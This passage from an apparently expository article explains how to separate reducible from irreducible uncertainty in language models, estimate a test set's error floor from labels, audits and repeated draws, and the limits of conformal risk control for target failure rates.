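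Clarification doesn't work for the covered digit. No rewording of the question reveals the digit, so the model stays split under every clarification and the method classes the uncertainty as epistemic. A clarification such as "the digit is a 3" would make the bit count as aleatoric, but "the poet was born in 1871" would do the same for a date the model simply doesn't know. Hou and colleagues assume that ambiguity in the input is the only source of aleatoric uncertainty, which excludes photographs with missing evidence unless the system has a separate way to detect that evidence is missing.

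### Reading the responses

Responses often contain more than a final answer. When a model was asked who was prime minister of Canada in 1920, some of its responses named Arthur Meighen and mentioned that he took office in July. Others named Robert Borden and mentioned that he served until July. Both sets have the facts right but differ over what "in 1920" means.

Nan, He and colleagues (2025) turn this example into a general method in *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* They sampled ten responses per question from each of two older models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and kept the questions on which the answers varied most. They then used OpenAI's o1-mini to classify the disagreement across all ten responses as the result of an ambiguous question, a gap in knowledge or both.

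To check o1-mini's labels, the researchers clarified every question and measured how much the entropy of the answers fell. On AmbigQA, it fell by 37.1% for Llama where o1-mini had attributed the uncertainty to an ambiguous question, and by 24.3% where it had attributed it to missing knowledge. For GPT-3.5, the figures were 42.1% and 30.2%.

The differences are in the expected direction but small compared with the falls. Some of each fall would probably have happened without clarification, because selecting questions for high entropy in one batch of ten responses favours batches that were unusually varied by chance. On a set of elementary science questions, the gap between the two labels for GPT-3.5 was only 4 percentage points. Nan and colleagues had no correct labels to check o1-mini's diagnoses against, so their accuracy is unknown.

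Their evidence for knowledge gaps is more direct. For uncertain physics questions from MMLU-Pro, o1-mini named the missing concept and a web search supplied a short explanation of it. GPT-4o's accuracy on these questions rose from 29.6% to 72.2%, while Llama's rose only from 28.3% to 34.8%. If a model gets a question right after reading a fact about the world, its earlier error was reducible.

A failure that remains after the model reads an explanation is harder to interpret. Nan and colleagues examined 20 physics and 20 chemistry questions by hand and found that the model still got 12 of the physics questions and 11 of the chemistry questions wrong after reading the explanation, usually because of faulty logic or errors in long calculations. Those failures are reducible too, although the retrieved passage didn't remove them.

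### Varying one source at a time

Taparia and colleagues divide uncertainty into input ambiguity, knowledge gaps and decoding randomness, meaning the variation that comes from sampling tokens. They measure each one by changing a single ingredient and holding the rest fixed:

- For input ambiguity, the model answers five paraphrases of the question.
- For knowledge gaps, five variants of the model answer the same question. Each variant has a small set of additional parameters, trained from a different random seed.
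- For decoding randomness, one model answers the same question five times with sampling switched on.

In each case, the score is the entropy of the five answers after merging those with the same meaning. Taparia and colleagues then tested how well each score predicted wrong answers on GSM8K and on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions.

| Test and model | Input score, AUROC | Knowledge score, AUROC | Decoding score, AUROC |
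|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, Llama 3 8B | 0.705 | 0.499 | 0.731 |
| TriviaQA, Gemma 3 27B | 0.761 | 0.498 | 0.636 |
| GSM8K, Llama 3 8B | 0.518 | 0.598 | 0.533 |
| GSM8K, Gemma 3 27B | 0.334 | 0.500 | 0.383 |

The knowledge score did no better than chance on TriviaQA, where missing knowledge should be a common cause of failure. Five variants of one model share nearly everything the original learned, so they probably also lack the same knowledge. For Gemma on GSM8K, the input and decoding scores were worse than chance, which means wrong answers tended to vary less than right ones.

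The input score also measures the model's sensitivity to wording, not the number of readings a question has. Paraphrases that preserve the meaning of "How much was the bill?" still don't mention the tip, so the invented assistant would give the first reading for all five and score zero for ambiguity. When a question has only one reading, a high score shows a fault in the model.

Taparia and colleagues warn that their three scores don't add up to a total, because an ambiguous prompt can also increase the variation from sampling. Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Origins of Stochasticity*, identify four sources of variation: the input, the parameters, the token probabilities and the decoding process. They also say the input and the parameters influence the other two. Knowing the stage at which variation enters isn't enough to tell whether the resulting failure is reducible.

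A model's internal activations also provide information. In *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, Chen, de Melo and colleagues (2025) ask a model whether it can answer a question accurately and combine the probability of "yes" across its layers, before it writes anything. For the smallest of their three models, this score had an AUROC of 64.7% for predicting correct answers on TriviaQA. They designed the score for questions with definite answers. A low score on the covered digit would correctly warn of likely failure, but it would look the same as a low score on the poet's date.

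### Do the two terms have a fixed meaning?

Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, argue that the poor results have a deeper cause, which is that researchers use contradictory definitions of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. In their main example, a learner has ruled out all but two hypotheses about a yes-or-no question, one under which the answer is certainly yes and one under which it is certainly no. Epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum if it means disagreement among the remaining hypotheses, but close to its minimum if it means how many remain. A third group of researchers measures it by distance from the training data, which the example doesn't give enough information to calculate.

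Researchers also disagree about what counts as aleatoric uncertainty. If someone fits a straight line to data that follow a curve, some error remains however much data they collect. Some researchers therefore call that error aleatoric, but others object that a more flexible model would remove it. The floor excludes this error because it is the lowest failure rate over all possible rules.

Kirchhof and colleagues also cite experiments by Mucsányi and others on image classifiers, in which estimates of the two uncertainties had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999. Each estimate performed about as well as the other on the task the other was designed for. This is strong evidence that the estimators fail to separate the two uncertainties, but weaker evidence that the uncertainties are the same, because two bad measurements can agree closely if both mostly reflect how hard an image is to classify.

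For chatbots, the most important objection is that the type of uncertainty seems to depend on whether the assistant can ask a question. Given only "How much was the bill?", the assistant can't know which amount the asker wants, so the uncertainty looks aleatoric. If it can ask, the uncertainty is reducible and looks epistemic. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen had earlier raised this point about engineering models, concluding that the labels express a modeller's choice about which uncertainties to try to reduce.

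Young uses a related point about training data to prove that no classification of uncertainty can satisfy both the mutual-information formula and the common definition of epistemic uncertainty as the part that disappears with more training data. Suppose one company's forms have a box marked T, which contains either the total or the tax with equal probability, and no training document comes from that company. More documents from the same sources as the training set will never show which amount the box contains, but one labelled form from the company would. The mutual-information formula counts this as 1 bit of epistemic uncertainty, however large the training set grows. The common definition excludes it because more training data from those sources doesn't remove it.

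Young therefore splits epistemic uncertainty into a part that more of the same data would remove and a part that only data from elsewhere would remove. In practice, the boundary is blurred. If the company's forms made up one in a million training documents, more of the same data would eventually resolve the question, but a sample of a few thousand documents would almost certainly contain none.

Critics of the distinction disagree about whether to keep it. Kirchhof and colleagues grant that the terms convey a rough idea and are still useful in training, for example when choosing which examples to label next, as long as authors define them. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) proposes replacing them with a measure of uncertainty derived from the decision someone has to make and the loss from getting it wrong. It also treats the mutual-information score as an estimate of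 how much uncertainty more data would remove, and warns that the estimate can be far off.

When all wrong answers are penalized equally and the probabilities are the true ones, that approach gives the Bayes error. Disputes over the term "aleatoric" don't affect this number once an evaluator has stated what the system receives and which answers count as right.

### Facts that the training data rarely contain

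Some errors are irreducible for a given training set even though the lowest possible error on the question is zero. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn.

Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't infer one it has never seen from the ones it has. Kalai and colleagues analyse such arbitrary facts with Alan Turing's idea for estimating how much a sample has missed. If a birdwatcher records 100 birds, and 20 of them belong to species seen only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. Similarly, we can estimate how often a new question will concern a fact that never appeared in training from the share of training examples whose fact appears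 only once.

They call this share the *singleton rate*, sr. Let N be the number of training examples and M the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. For a model trained only on these examples, with probability at least 99%,

error rate ≥ sr − 2/M − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the gap between how often the model writes answers to which it assigns a probability above 1/M and how often those answers occur in the training distribution. Kalai and colleagues argue that δ should be small after *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, because a large δ would mean simply rescaling the model's probabilities could improve its predictions.

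With a singleton rate of 20% and 100 million examples, the bound is 18.0% minus δ. With one million examples, it drops to 7.7% minus δ because the correction for sample size is much larger. The bound is nearly tight for large training sets. In the 100 million case, an efficient method can keep δ at zero with an error rate of at most 20.1%.

The bound has limits that popular accounts of "the inevitability of hallucination" tend to omit. It assumes that the training data contain no mistakes and that the answers to different questions are unrelated. It also applies to calibrated models. A model that always wrote "I don't know" would make no errors, because the theorem doesn't count that response as an error, but its δ would be large. Kalai and colleagues say that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, which have been through pretraining alone.

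A model with no information about a birthday might reasonably give each of the 365 dates the same probability, and its answers would then vary as much as if the date were random. The epistemic part, D, would be log₂ 365, or about 8.5 bits, and the aleatoric part would be zero. An evaluator looking only at the samples could easily mistake this for an unanswerable question, and drawing more samples would not supply the missing date.

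Outside information can help tell ambiguity from ignorance. A training document that states the birthday, or a search that finds it in a public register, would remove the error without any change to the question. A search can't recover a covered digit in Group C unless another record of that document exists.

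## Estimating the floor on a test set

The floor of a test set is an average over its questions, so an evaluator can estimate it without diagnosing every question. Overestimates on some questions can offset underestimates on others. But most of the methods below tend to produce errors in one direction, so the evaluator has to know which direction that is.

In the invented example, the firm can see its assistant's failure rate of about 24%, but not the floor of 6.5% or the voting plateau of 21.5%.

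### Several human labels per question

If a question has two possible answers and c is the true probability of one of them, the best guess is wrong with probability min(c, 1 − c). Ishida and colleagues average this quantity over n questions:

estimated floor = (1/n) Σ min(cᵢ, 1 − cᵢ).

When the cᵢ are exact, the estimate is unbiased, and with probability at least 1 − δ it is within √(ln(2/δ)/(8n)) of the floor. For 1,000 questions at 95% confidence, that margin is 2.1 percentage points. The calculation doesn't use a model or the inputs, so a hospital could run it on its doctors' stated confidence in each diagnosis without releasing any patient records.

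Nobody knows c exactly, so evaluators substitute the share of annotators who chose each answer. Suppose three annotators look at a half-covered digit and each picks 3 or 8 at random. A quarter of the time all three agree, and the estimate for that question is 0. Otherwise they split two to one, and the estimate is 1/3. The expected estimate is therefore 3/4 × 1/3 = 0.25, but the true value is 0.5. The estimate is too low because the formula treats the answer with more votes as the more likely one, even though a small group can produce a majority by chance.

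| Annotators per question | Expected estimate when the truth is 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 0.38 |
| 50 | 0.44 |
| 100 | 0.46 |

With three annotators, the expected estimate for any two-answer question is c(1 − c). For the firm's test, Group C (the covered digits) would contribute 100 × 0.25 = 25 failures and Group D (the two readings of "the bill") 50 × 0.21 = 10.5. If nobody made a mistake on the clear questions, the firm would estimate a floor of 3.6%, just over half the true floor.

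Ushio and colleagues prove that this error never raises the expected estimate above the floor if the labels are independent draws from the true probabilities. With m labels per question, the expected shortfall on a question is at most the smaller of c(1 − c)/(m|2c − 1|) and √(π/(2m)). This bound shrinks as 1/m on lopsided questions, but only as 1/√m on those near an even split. For CIFAR-10 pictures sorted into animals and everything else, with about 50 labels per picture, they bound the bias at 0.28 percentage points, compared with 55.7 under the older bound by Ishida and colleagues.

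The bias disappears if the evaluator knows, from a source other than the labels, which answer to each question is more likely. Ishida and colleagues show that the evaluator can then average the share of labels that go against the more likely answer, and that this estimate is unbiased even with one label per question. Using the majority vote of the same three annotators to choose the more likely answer brings the bias back.

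The formula also requires labels drawn from what askers actually meant. Three annotators asked "How much was the bill?" may all give the amount before the tip because they think most people mean that. The estimate is then 0, and adding more annotators who reason the same way would not change it. The firm could get the right labels by asking past users which amount they wanted. If it already knows that the first reading is the more common one, one reply per question is enough.

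### Careless and distorted labels

Careless annotators push the estimate up. Suppose each of three annotators slips on 5% of questions, and that slips on a given question always produce the same wrong answer. The 850 clear questions have a floor of zero, but slips add about 40 failures (850 × 0.05 × 0.95), which raises the estimate for the whole test from 3.6% to 7.6%. If the slip rate were about 3.6%, the two biases would happen to cancel and the firm's estimate would be correct.

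Harder working conditions have the same effect. A network scored a lower error on CIFAR-10 than the floor estimated from people's votes on the shrunken pictures. Ishida and colleagues first suspected that the network had overfitted to the test set, but its error stayed below the estimate on a version without pictures duplicated from the training data and on a newly collected test set. A floor and a failure rate are comparable only if they refer to the same labels, and when the researchers graded the network against labels drawn from those same votes, its error was level with the estimate or slightly above it.

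Ushio and colleagues correct distorted shares using one true label per question. They sort the questions by the annotators' shares and replace the shares with the non-decreasing sequence closest to the true labels in squared error, a procedure called isotonic regression. Then they apply the usual formula. Suppose annotators split 60 to 40 on each of a hundred pictures, but the true label matches the majority on 95 of them. The corrected share is 0.95, and each picture contributes 0.05 to the estimate instead of 0.40.

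The correction requires only that the annotators' shares put the questions in the right order. Well-calibrated probabilities aren't enough if they don't also do this. Suppose half the pictures show animals and every picture is clear. A labeller who writes "50% animal" on each one is perfectly calibrated, but the formula gives a floor of 50% when the true floor is zero. The answer key can supply the true labels, as in Group C, where the test's makers had the original documents, but any mistakes in the key then affect the estimate. The proofs cover questions with two possible answers, and Ushio and colleagues leave larger numbers of answers to future work.

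Nobody knows the true floor on real data, so the estimator was checked by flipping known shares of the labels and seeing whether the estimate rose as it should. Isotonic regression was among the best methods on most datasets. Evaluators can run the same check on their own test sets.

Repeated ratings by one language model can't replace several annotators. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had models judge each item ten times under various prompts. Across 21 combinations of model and prompt, the ten ratings were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings.

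### What two answers per question reveal about voting

The assistant's own samples are no substitute either. Suppose the firm put the assistant's answer shares into the formula, using 1 minus the largest share where there are more than two answers. Group A would contribute 70 failures, Group B 60, Group C 50 and Group D none, giving an estimated floor of 18.0%. Most of that would come from questions whose actual floor is zero.

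We can estimate the plateau from samples. In *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference*, Liu (2026) works out how much we can learn about it from two graded answers per question, using a majority vote on questions with two possible answers. Let q be the model's chance of being right on a question. The share of single answers that are right estimates μ, the average of q, and the share of pairs in which both answers are right estimates ν, the average of q².

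For the assistant, μ is 0.76 and ν is 0.6405. Both answers are right on 64.05% of questions, exactly one is right on 23.9%, and neither is right on 12.05%. Many different mixtures of easy and hard questions would produce this table. Liu finds the lowest and highest voting accuracy that any of them allows. With three votes, the limits are

ν + 2(μ − ν)²/(1 − μ) and 3ν − 2ν²/μ,

or 75.95% and 84.2%. A single draw is right 76% of the time, so the table narrowly fails to guarantee that three votes help. A gain is certain only when pairs with exactly one right answer are more than twice as common as pairs with none, and here 23.9% falls just short of 24.1%.

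For a table like this one, the accuracy of an unlimited majority vote lies between 2ν − μ and 3μ − 2ν, which are 52.1% and 99.9% here. The failure rate at the plateau could therefore be anywhere from 0.1% to 47.9%. The range is wide because an unlimited vote depends on whether the model is right more or less than half the time on each question, and two answers per question barely show this when the rate is close to half. With more than two possible answers, a right answer can win without a majority, so 99.9% is no longer an upper limit for the plurality vote, but 52.1% is still a lower limit.

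The limits are more useful for small numbers of votes. Liu tested small open models on two yes-or-no tasks, recognising duplicate questions and judging whether a sentence answers a question. In two held-out settings, two answers per question were enough to guarantee that three votes would gain at least 0.70 and 0.72 percentage points, after allowing for sampling error. With a third answer, the measured gains were 3.22 and 4.65 points. In another setting, a Qwen model gave one right and one wrong answer on only 0.6% of questions. This capped the possible gain from three or five votes at under half a point, so an evaluator could have skipped the extra calls.

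Adding questions makes the estimates of μ and ν more precise but doesn't narrow the range between the limits. In a companion paper, Liu proves that J graded answers per question determine the accuracy of votes of up to J answers. Two populations of questions can have identical records and still differ in the accuracy of larger votes. An evaluator who needs the plateau has to draw many answers per question or assume something about how difficulty varies.

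### How many independent draws a repeated draw is worth

Estimating the failure rate of a single draw requires the opposite design. Suppose each draw scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let s be the overall accuracy. The score of one draw on a randomly chosen question has variance s(1 − s). Two draws on the same question tend to succeed or fail together because the question is easy or hard for both. The correlation between their scores, ρ, is the *intraclass correlation*.

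The sum of n scores on one question has n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, so the variance of their average is

s(1 − s) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]/n.

An average over k different questions with one draw each has variance s(1 − s)/k. Setting the two equal gives the *effective number of samples*,

k = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ),

which approaches 1/ρ as n grows. The table of pairs supplies the correlation, since ρ = (ν − μ²)/(μ(1 − μ)). For the assistant this is 0.0629/0.1824, or about 0.34. Five draws on one question are therefore worth about 2.1 independent ones, and no number of draws is worth more than 2.9.

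| Design | Standard error of the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1,000 questions, 1 draw each | 1.35 points |
| 1,000 questions, 5 draws each | 0.93 points |
| 1,000 questions, unlimited draws | 0.79 points |
| 5,000 questions, 1 draw each | 0.60 points |

Measured correlations are often higher than the assistant's. Bay and Yearick found values from 0.41 to 0.61 in logs with 10,000 draws per maths problem, so those 10,000 draws are worth about two independent ones. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) reports a wider range for agents, from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, a test of multi-step tasks with tools, and from 0.50 to 0.71 on FRAMES, a test of finding facts in several documents. The lowest value came from GPT-4o on GAIA's hardest level, where it was right 6.6% of the time.

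In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times on each of 99 recent programming problems, with two prompts. The median correlation between runs on the same problem was 0.74. Models passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems, so there was little variation for repetition to average out. Compared with a single run, even unlimited runs would have narrowed the confidence interval by 14% for the median model and by at most 23% for any model. The researchers used a low temperature of 0.3 and warn that a higher one would leave more variation for repetition to remove.

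A common mistake is to treat five runs on 99 problems as 495 independent trials. In this study, that made the interval about half the correct width for a claim about new problems and about twice the correct width for a claim about those 99 problems alone, because differences in difficulty add no uncertainty when the problems are fixed. With the correct intervals, 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs on the leaderboard were statistically indistinguishable. Even Mustahsan and colleagues, who recommend reporting the intraclass correlation, divide by the total number of runs in their formula for the confidence interval.

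New questions cost more than new draws, since someone has to write and check them. Zhou and colleagues derive the number of draws per question that gives the most precision for a fixed budget,

R = √((1 − ρ)/ρ × cost of a question/cost of a draw),

written here in terms of ρ. For the assistant, five draws per question are optimal when a new question costs about 13 times as much as a draw. On their programming problems the break-even ratio was between 70 and 90. Checked questions often cost far more than that, so repetition can be sensible after all. They also point out that an evaluator needs at least two runs to estimate ρ in the first place.

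### Restoring what the input lacks

In a *paired restoration test*, a model answers each question twice, once as users send it and once with the hidden evidence or missing premise restored. The difference in failures shows how much the missing information matters to that model, which is not the same as the floor.

Suppose the firm retakes the 100 photographs in Group C with the thumb out of the way. The assistant now reads them as well as it reads Group A and fails on about 10, so failures fall by 40. But the floor on these questions fell by 50, from 50 to zero. The test understates the change because the assistant makes mistakes of its own on clear photographs. In general,

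fall in failures = fall in the floor + fall in the model's reducible errors,

and here the second term is −10.

The second term can also be large and positive. If a thumb covers a receipt's total but the item prices add up to it, the floor is zero with or without the thumb. If a model fails on 60% of the covered receipts and 10% of the uncovered ones, removing the thumb lowers its error rate by 50 points, and all of that error was reducible. Pothiraj and colleagues put black boxes on their pictures, which raised the models' errors in the same way, though people counted well with the boxes in place. A restoration test alone therefore gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on the floor.

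In the tests by Huang and colleagues, agents with full instructions still failed 23.5% of the time. Missing information can't explain those failures, so restoring a deleted goal or constraint can't be expected to remove them. Their estimate of what clarification would achieve may still be too high, because an agent that gets clarification after spending half its time on the wrong file may do worse than one with full instructions from the start.

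How Pu and colleagues chose their tasks also affects the comparison. On MCP-Atlas, they kept only tasks that each of three models had solved at least once in three attempts. Those three models therefore scored 100% on the full instructions, while two models not used in the selection scored 87% and 93%. Some of the three models' successes were probably lucky, so part of their later decline would have appeared even if nothing had been deleted from the instructions. An evaluator can avoid this by rerunning the full version alongside the altered one after choosing the tasks.

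Deleting a detail can also turn a question into a different but clear one. In an example from Pu and colleagues, "Find me all users between the age of 18-34" becomes "Find me all users". An agent that returns every user has followed the new instruction and fails only because the old answer key is still in use. Pu and colleagues used a language model to find such cases, and it removed 18 of 233 candidates in one of their three sets of tasks.

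Repeated draws help more in paired tests, because differences in difficulty between questions largely cancel when both models answer the same questions, and most of the remaining noise comes from sampling. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found this pattern across a very large number of pairwise model comparisons. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models need to differ by about 11 points before an ordinary comparison is significant at the 5% level. Pairing the results by question lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging many draws per question lowers it to between 2 and 4 points.

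For one draw per version, Mustahsan and colleagues recommend McNemar's test, which uses only the questions whose outcome changed. In Group C, the firm would expect about 45 questions to go from wrong to right and 5 from right to wrong. The test statistic is (|45 − 5| − 1)²/(45 + 5) = 30.4, far above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. The fall of 40 points has a standard error of 5.8 points, which five draws per version would reduce to 2.6.

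Pairs of inputs that look identical but have different correct answers do give a lower bound. Suppose the firm finds two documents whose photographs look identical but whose hidden digits are a 3 and an 8. As with the conflicting labels in PolicyGuardBench, any system will fail on at least one of the two on average. Such pairs are rare in ordinary test sets, and counting them misses every open question that has no matching input in the set.

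### Auditing failed and passed questions

Experts can also estimate the floor by examining a random sample of the test. For each question, they record the probability that the best possible guess is wrong, given only what the system received. This probability is 0 for a clear question, 0.5 for a half-covered digit and 0.3 for a question whose readings split 70 to 30.

The sample has to include questions the system passed, because the assistant gets half of the covered digits right by luck, and those questions are as open as the ones it gets wrong. Suppose the firm audits 96 of the 240 failures and 152 of the 760 passes, and each sample happens to match the proportions of its group.

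| | Failed | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Questions in the test | 240 | 760 |
| Questions audited | 96 | 152 |
| Half-covered digit (0.5) | 20 | 10 |
| Two readings (0.3) | 6 | 7 |
| Clear (0) | 70 | 135 |
| Average over audited questions | 0.123 | 0.047 |

Weighting the averages for failures and passes by their shares of the test gives the true floor, 0.24 × 0.123 + 0.76 × 0.047 = 6.5%. Auditing only the failures and assuming the passes are clear would give 0.24 × 0.123 = 3.0%.

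A cruder calculation uses only failures. Of the 96 audited failures, 26 concern open questions, and those 26 make up 6.5% of the whole test. This matches the floor only because the assistant happens to guess as well as anyone could in Groups C and D. A system that guessed worse would fail more often on the same open questions, so on average this count is an upper bound on the floor.

The spread of values within each sample gives the standard error of the full audit:

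√(0.24² × 0.0430/96 + 0.76² × 0.0185/152) = 0.0098.

Here 0.0430 and 0.0185 are the variances of the recorded values among the audited failures and passes, respectively. The 95% interval runs from 4.6% to 8.4%. Nearly three-quarters of the estimate's variance comes from the passes, so if the firm pays for more audits, most of them should be of passes.

This interval covers only sampling error. If the experts assumed that the two readings were equally common, they would record 0.5 instead of 0.3 for Group D and arrive at 7.5%. They may also miss a way to work out a covered value from the rest of the page, and so treat a clear question as open. Having two experts judge each question separately shows how much the estimate depends on judgement, and published audits of answer keys suggest that it can depend on it a lot. The experts should also record any wrong keys they find as they go through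 the questions.

### When the audit finds nothing

The formula for the standard error fails when every audited question has the same value. If none of the 152 audited passes had been open, their variance would have been zero, and the formula would have given no sampling error, as if the firm had checked all 760. The exact Clopper-Pearson method avoids this by finding the range of rates compatible with the observed count.

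Suppose k of n independent trials have some property, such as a wrong answer in the key. The upper bound at 95% confidence is the rate at which a count of k or fewer would occur only 5% of the time. For k = 0, the probability of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the bound solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

With no failures in 300 trials, the upper bound p is 0.99%, so a system with a perfect record on 300 questions could still fail on about one in a hundred. One failure in 300 raises the bound to 1.6%. For k = 0, the bound is approximately 3/n, so showing that a rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. The earlier bound of 2.8% for the videos on which volunteers' most common answer was always correct comes from the exact formula with n = 104.

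Similarly, the lower bound is the rate at which k or more failures would occur only 5% of the time. A two-sided 95% interval uses 2.5% on each side, so with no failures in 300 trials its upper end is 1.2%. A report should include whether its bounds are one-sided or two-sided.

For the 152 passes, the one-sided bound is 2.0%, so up to 1.5% of the whole test could be open questions that the assistant happened to pass. An exact bound is conservative because counts are whole numbers, so the true confidence is usually somewhat above 95%.

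The trials have to be independent, so five perfect runs on each of 60 questions don't count as 300 trials. Counting each question once gives a bound of 4.9%, which holds whatever the intraclass correlation.

### Putting the estimates together

These methods differ in which side of the floor they tend to fall on.

| Method | Relation to the floor |
|---|---|
| Failure rate of any system or person, one answer per question (not pass@n) | Above |
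| Plateau under voting | Above, often far above |
| A few honest labels per question | Below on average |
| Labels from careless annotators or worse viewing conditions | Can be above or below |
| Labels corrected by isotonic regression | Approaches the floor with enough questions, if the order is right |
| Identical inputs with different right answers | Below |
| Fall in failures after restoring information | Can be above or below |
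| Expert audit of failures and passes | Centred on the floor if the experts' probabilities are right |

Anahtarci's certificate from unlabelled inputs doesn't belong in the table, because it applies only to learning from one model's labels.

A useful report gives the best upper bound, the best lower bound and a central estimate, each with its sampling error. It also states the input, the answer format and the grading rule. The firm could report a lower estimate of 3.6% from three careful annotators per question, an audit result of 6.5% with an interval from 4.6% to 8.4%, and an upper bound of 21.5% from voting with many draws. A better model would help most in the wide gap between the audit result and the upper bound. Testing one, or asking a few careful people to answer the same questions, would lower the upper bound.

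If a lower bound exceeds an upper bound by more than sampling error, the two are probably for different tasks, as they were with CIFAR-10.

The firm's target of 5.0% is below the audit's estimate of 6.5% but inside its interval, so auditing 248 questions isn't enough to tell whether any system could meet the target. If the estimate stayed the same, the firm would need to audit about 410 questions before the interval excluded 5.0%.

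## Target failure rates below the floor

The firm in the invented example wants at most 50 failures in 1,000, but the floor estimated from its audit is 65. Several methods are designed to keep a system's average failure rate at or below whatever α the user chooses, by deciding how many answers to return or which questions to refuse. None of them adds anything to the input, and they cannot achieve some values of α either.

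### Conformal risk control

Many of these methods build on *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022), which developed its method from an older technique called conformal prediction. Suppose the firm draws 20 answers to every question and scores each one, for example by the share of draws that agree with it. It returns every answer whose score reaches a cut-off. Lowering the cut-off can only add answers to the returned set, so it never removes an admissible one.

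To choose the cut-off, the firm runs the system on a calibration set of n questions with known answers. For each possible cut-off, it counts the number k of questions whose set contains no admissible answer. It then uses the highest cut-off for which

(k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

With n = 1,000 and α = 5%, the firm can accept up to 49 failures, since 50/1,001 is just under 5%. If the loss can take values between right and wrong, such as the share of a growth that a medical imaging system misses, k becomes the sum of the losses and the 1 added in the numerator becomes the largest possible loss.

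The probability that the set for a new question lacks an admissible answer is at most α. This guarantee requires the n calibration questions and the new question to be *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of the n + 1 questions is equally likely. Random draws from one unchanging stream of users satisfy this.

To prove this, suppose the firm could add the new question to the other 1,000 and pick the highest cut-off at which at most a share α of all 1,001 fail. The new question is equally likely to be any of the 1,001, so it would fail with probability at most α. The firm can't compute this cut-off because it doesn't know the new answer, so it counts the new question as a failure in advance, which explains the added 1. This can only lower the cut-off and enlarge the sets.

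The guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets as well as new questions. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on images of gut polyps, using 1,000 images for calibration and 781 for testing, with a target of missing at most 10% of each polyp's pixels on average. Over 1,000 random splits, the miss rate averaged 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 points. If the results were roughly bell-shaped, the miss rate exceeded 10% in about 45% of the splits. Some of that variation comes from the choice of test images, but a firm calibrates only once and doesn't know whether its calibration set gives a miss rate above the target.

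Averaging over questions also hides differences between groups. A system that fails on 5% of all questions can still fail for 30% of the people whose question can be read two ways.

### Targets that no cut-off can meet

The theorem requires the most cautious setting to already meet the target on every question. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) states this assumption, and *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) assumes that the loss falls to zero for the largest sets. The assumption holds on a multiple-choice test, because the largest set contains every option. But when a model writes free text, the largest set contains only the 20 samples, so a question with a sampling failure fails at every cut-off.

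*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* also requires α to exceed 1/(n + 1). With 1,000 calibration questions, the target failure rate must therefore be above 1/1,001, or 0.0999%, no matter how good the system is.

Earlier methods for language models assumed away the problem of missing answers. *ConU* (2024) calibrates a cut-off on the uncertainty of sampled answers. According to *MiRD* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), ConU assumes that every set of samples contains an admissible answer. *Sample Then Identify* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2024) presented TRON, a method for questions about videos that also chooses how many samples to draw. For each calibration question, TRON records how many samples the model needed to produce its first correct answer. It then sorts these counts from smallest to largest and takes the one in position (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where N is the number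 of calibration questions. With 1,000 questions and α = 5%, this is the 951st smallest count.

A question that the model never gets right has no such count, and TRON requires at least one correct sample for every calibration question. Suppose the firm drops 15 such questions out of 1,000 and sets α at 1%. The method takes the 977th smallest of the remaining 985 counts, which leaves up to 0.9% of solvable questions without a correct sample. About 1.5% of new users' questions will still be unsolvable, so the true failure rate could be as high as 2.4%.

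*SAFER* (Wang, Fan and Wang, 2025) measured this effect on TriviaQA by leaving the unsolved questions in the test. When the target was 3%, TRON's failure rate with the small open model OpenChat-3.5 was above 6%.

SAFER keeps the unsolved questions in the calibration set. For each number of samples up to a maximum, it counts the calibration questions without an admissible answer and computes the exact Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the true rate of such questions. It then uses the smallest number of samples whose bound is at most α, the target failure rate. If the maximum number isn't enough, SAFER abstains for every question at that α, not just for particular ones.

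SAFER then removes unreliable answers from the samples. A second risk level, β, limits the chance of discarding every admissible answer. The total failure rate is at most α + β − αβ, with 95% confidence in the reported experiments. When α and β were both 5%, the limit was 9.75%, and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B had an average failure rate of 8.4% on TriviaQA. With β raised to 10%, filtering cut the average number of answers from 7.9 to 5.5.

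### The minimum achievable risk level

In *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models*, Li and colleagues turn the same obstacle into a number that an evaluator can report. Their *minimum achievable risk level* is the number of sampling failures in the calibration set divided by n + 1. With 15 sampling failures in 1,000 calibration questions, it is

15/1,001 = 1.499%.

They state that their method meets any target at or above this level. Their rule for choosing the cut-off, however, is the one from conformal risk control, which adds 1 to the failures. Even if the system returns all its samples, the rule needs

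(15 + 1)/1,001 = 1.598% ≤ α.

No cut-off satisfies the rule for a target of 1.55%, although that target is above the stated minimum. The gap between the stated minimum and the lowest target the rule can meet hardly matters with 1,000 questions, but it would be nearly 2 percentage points with 50.

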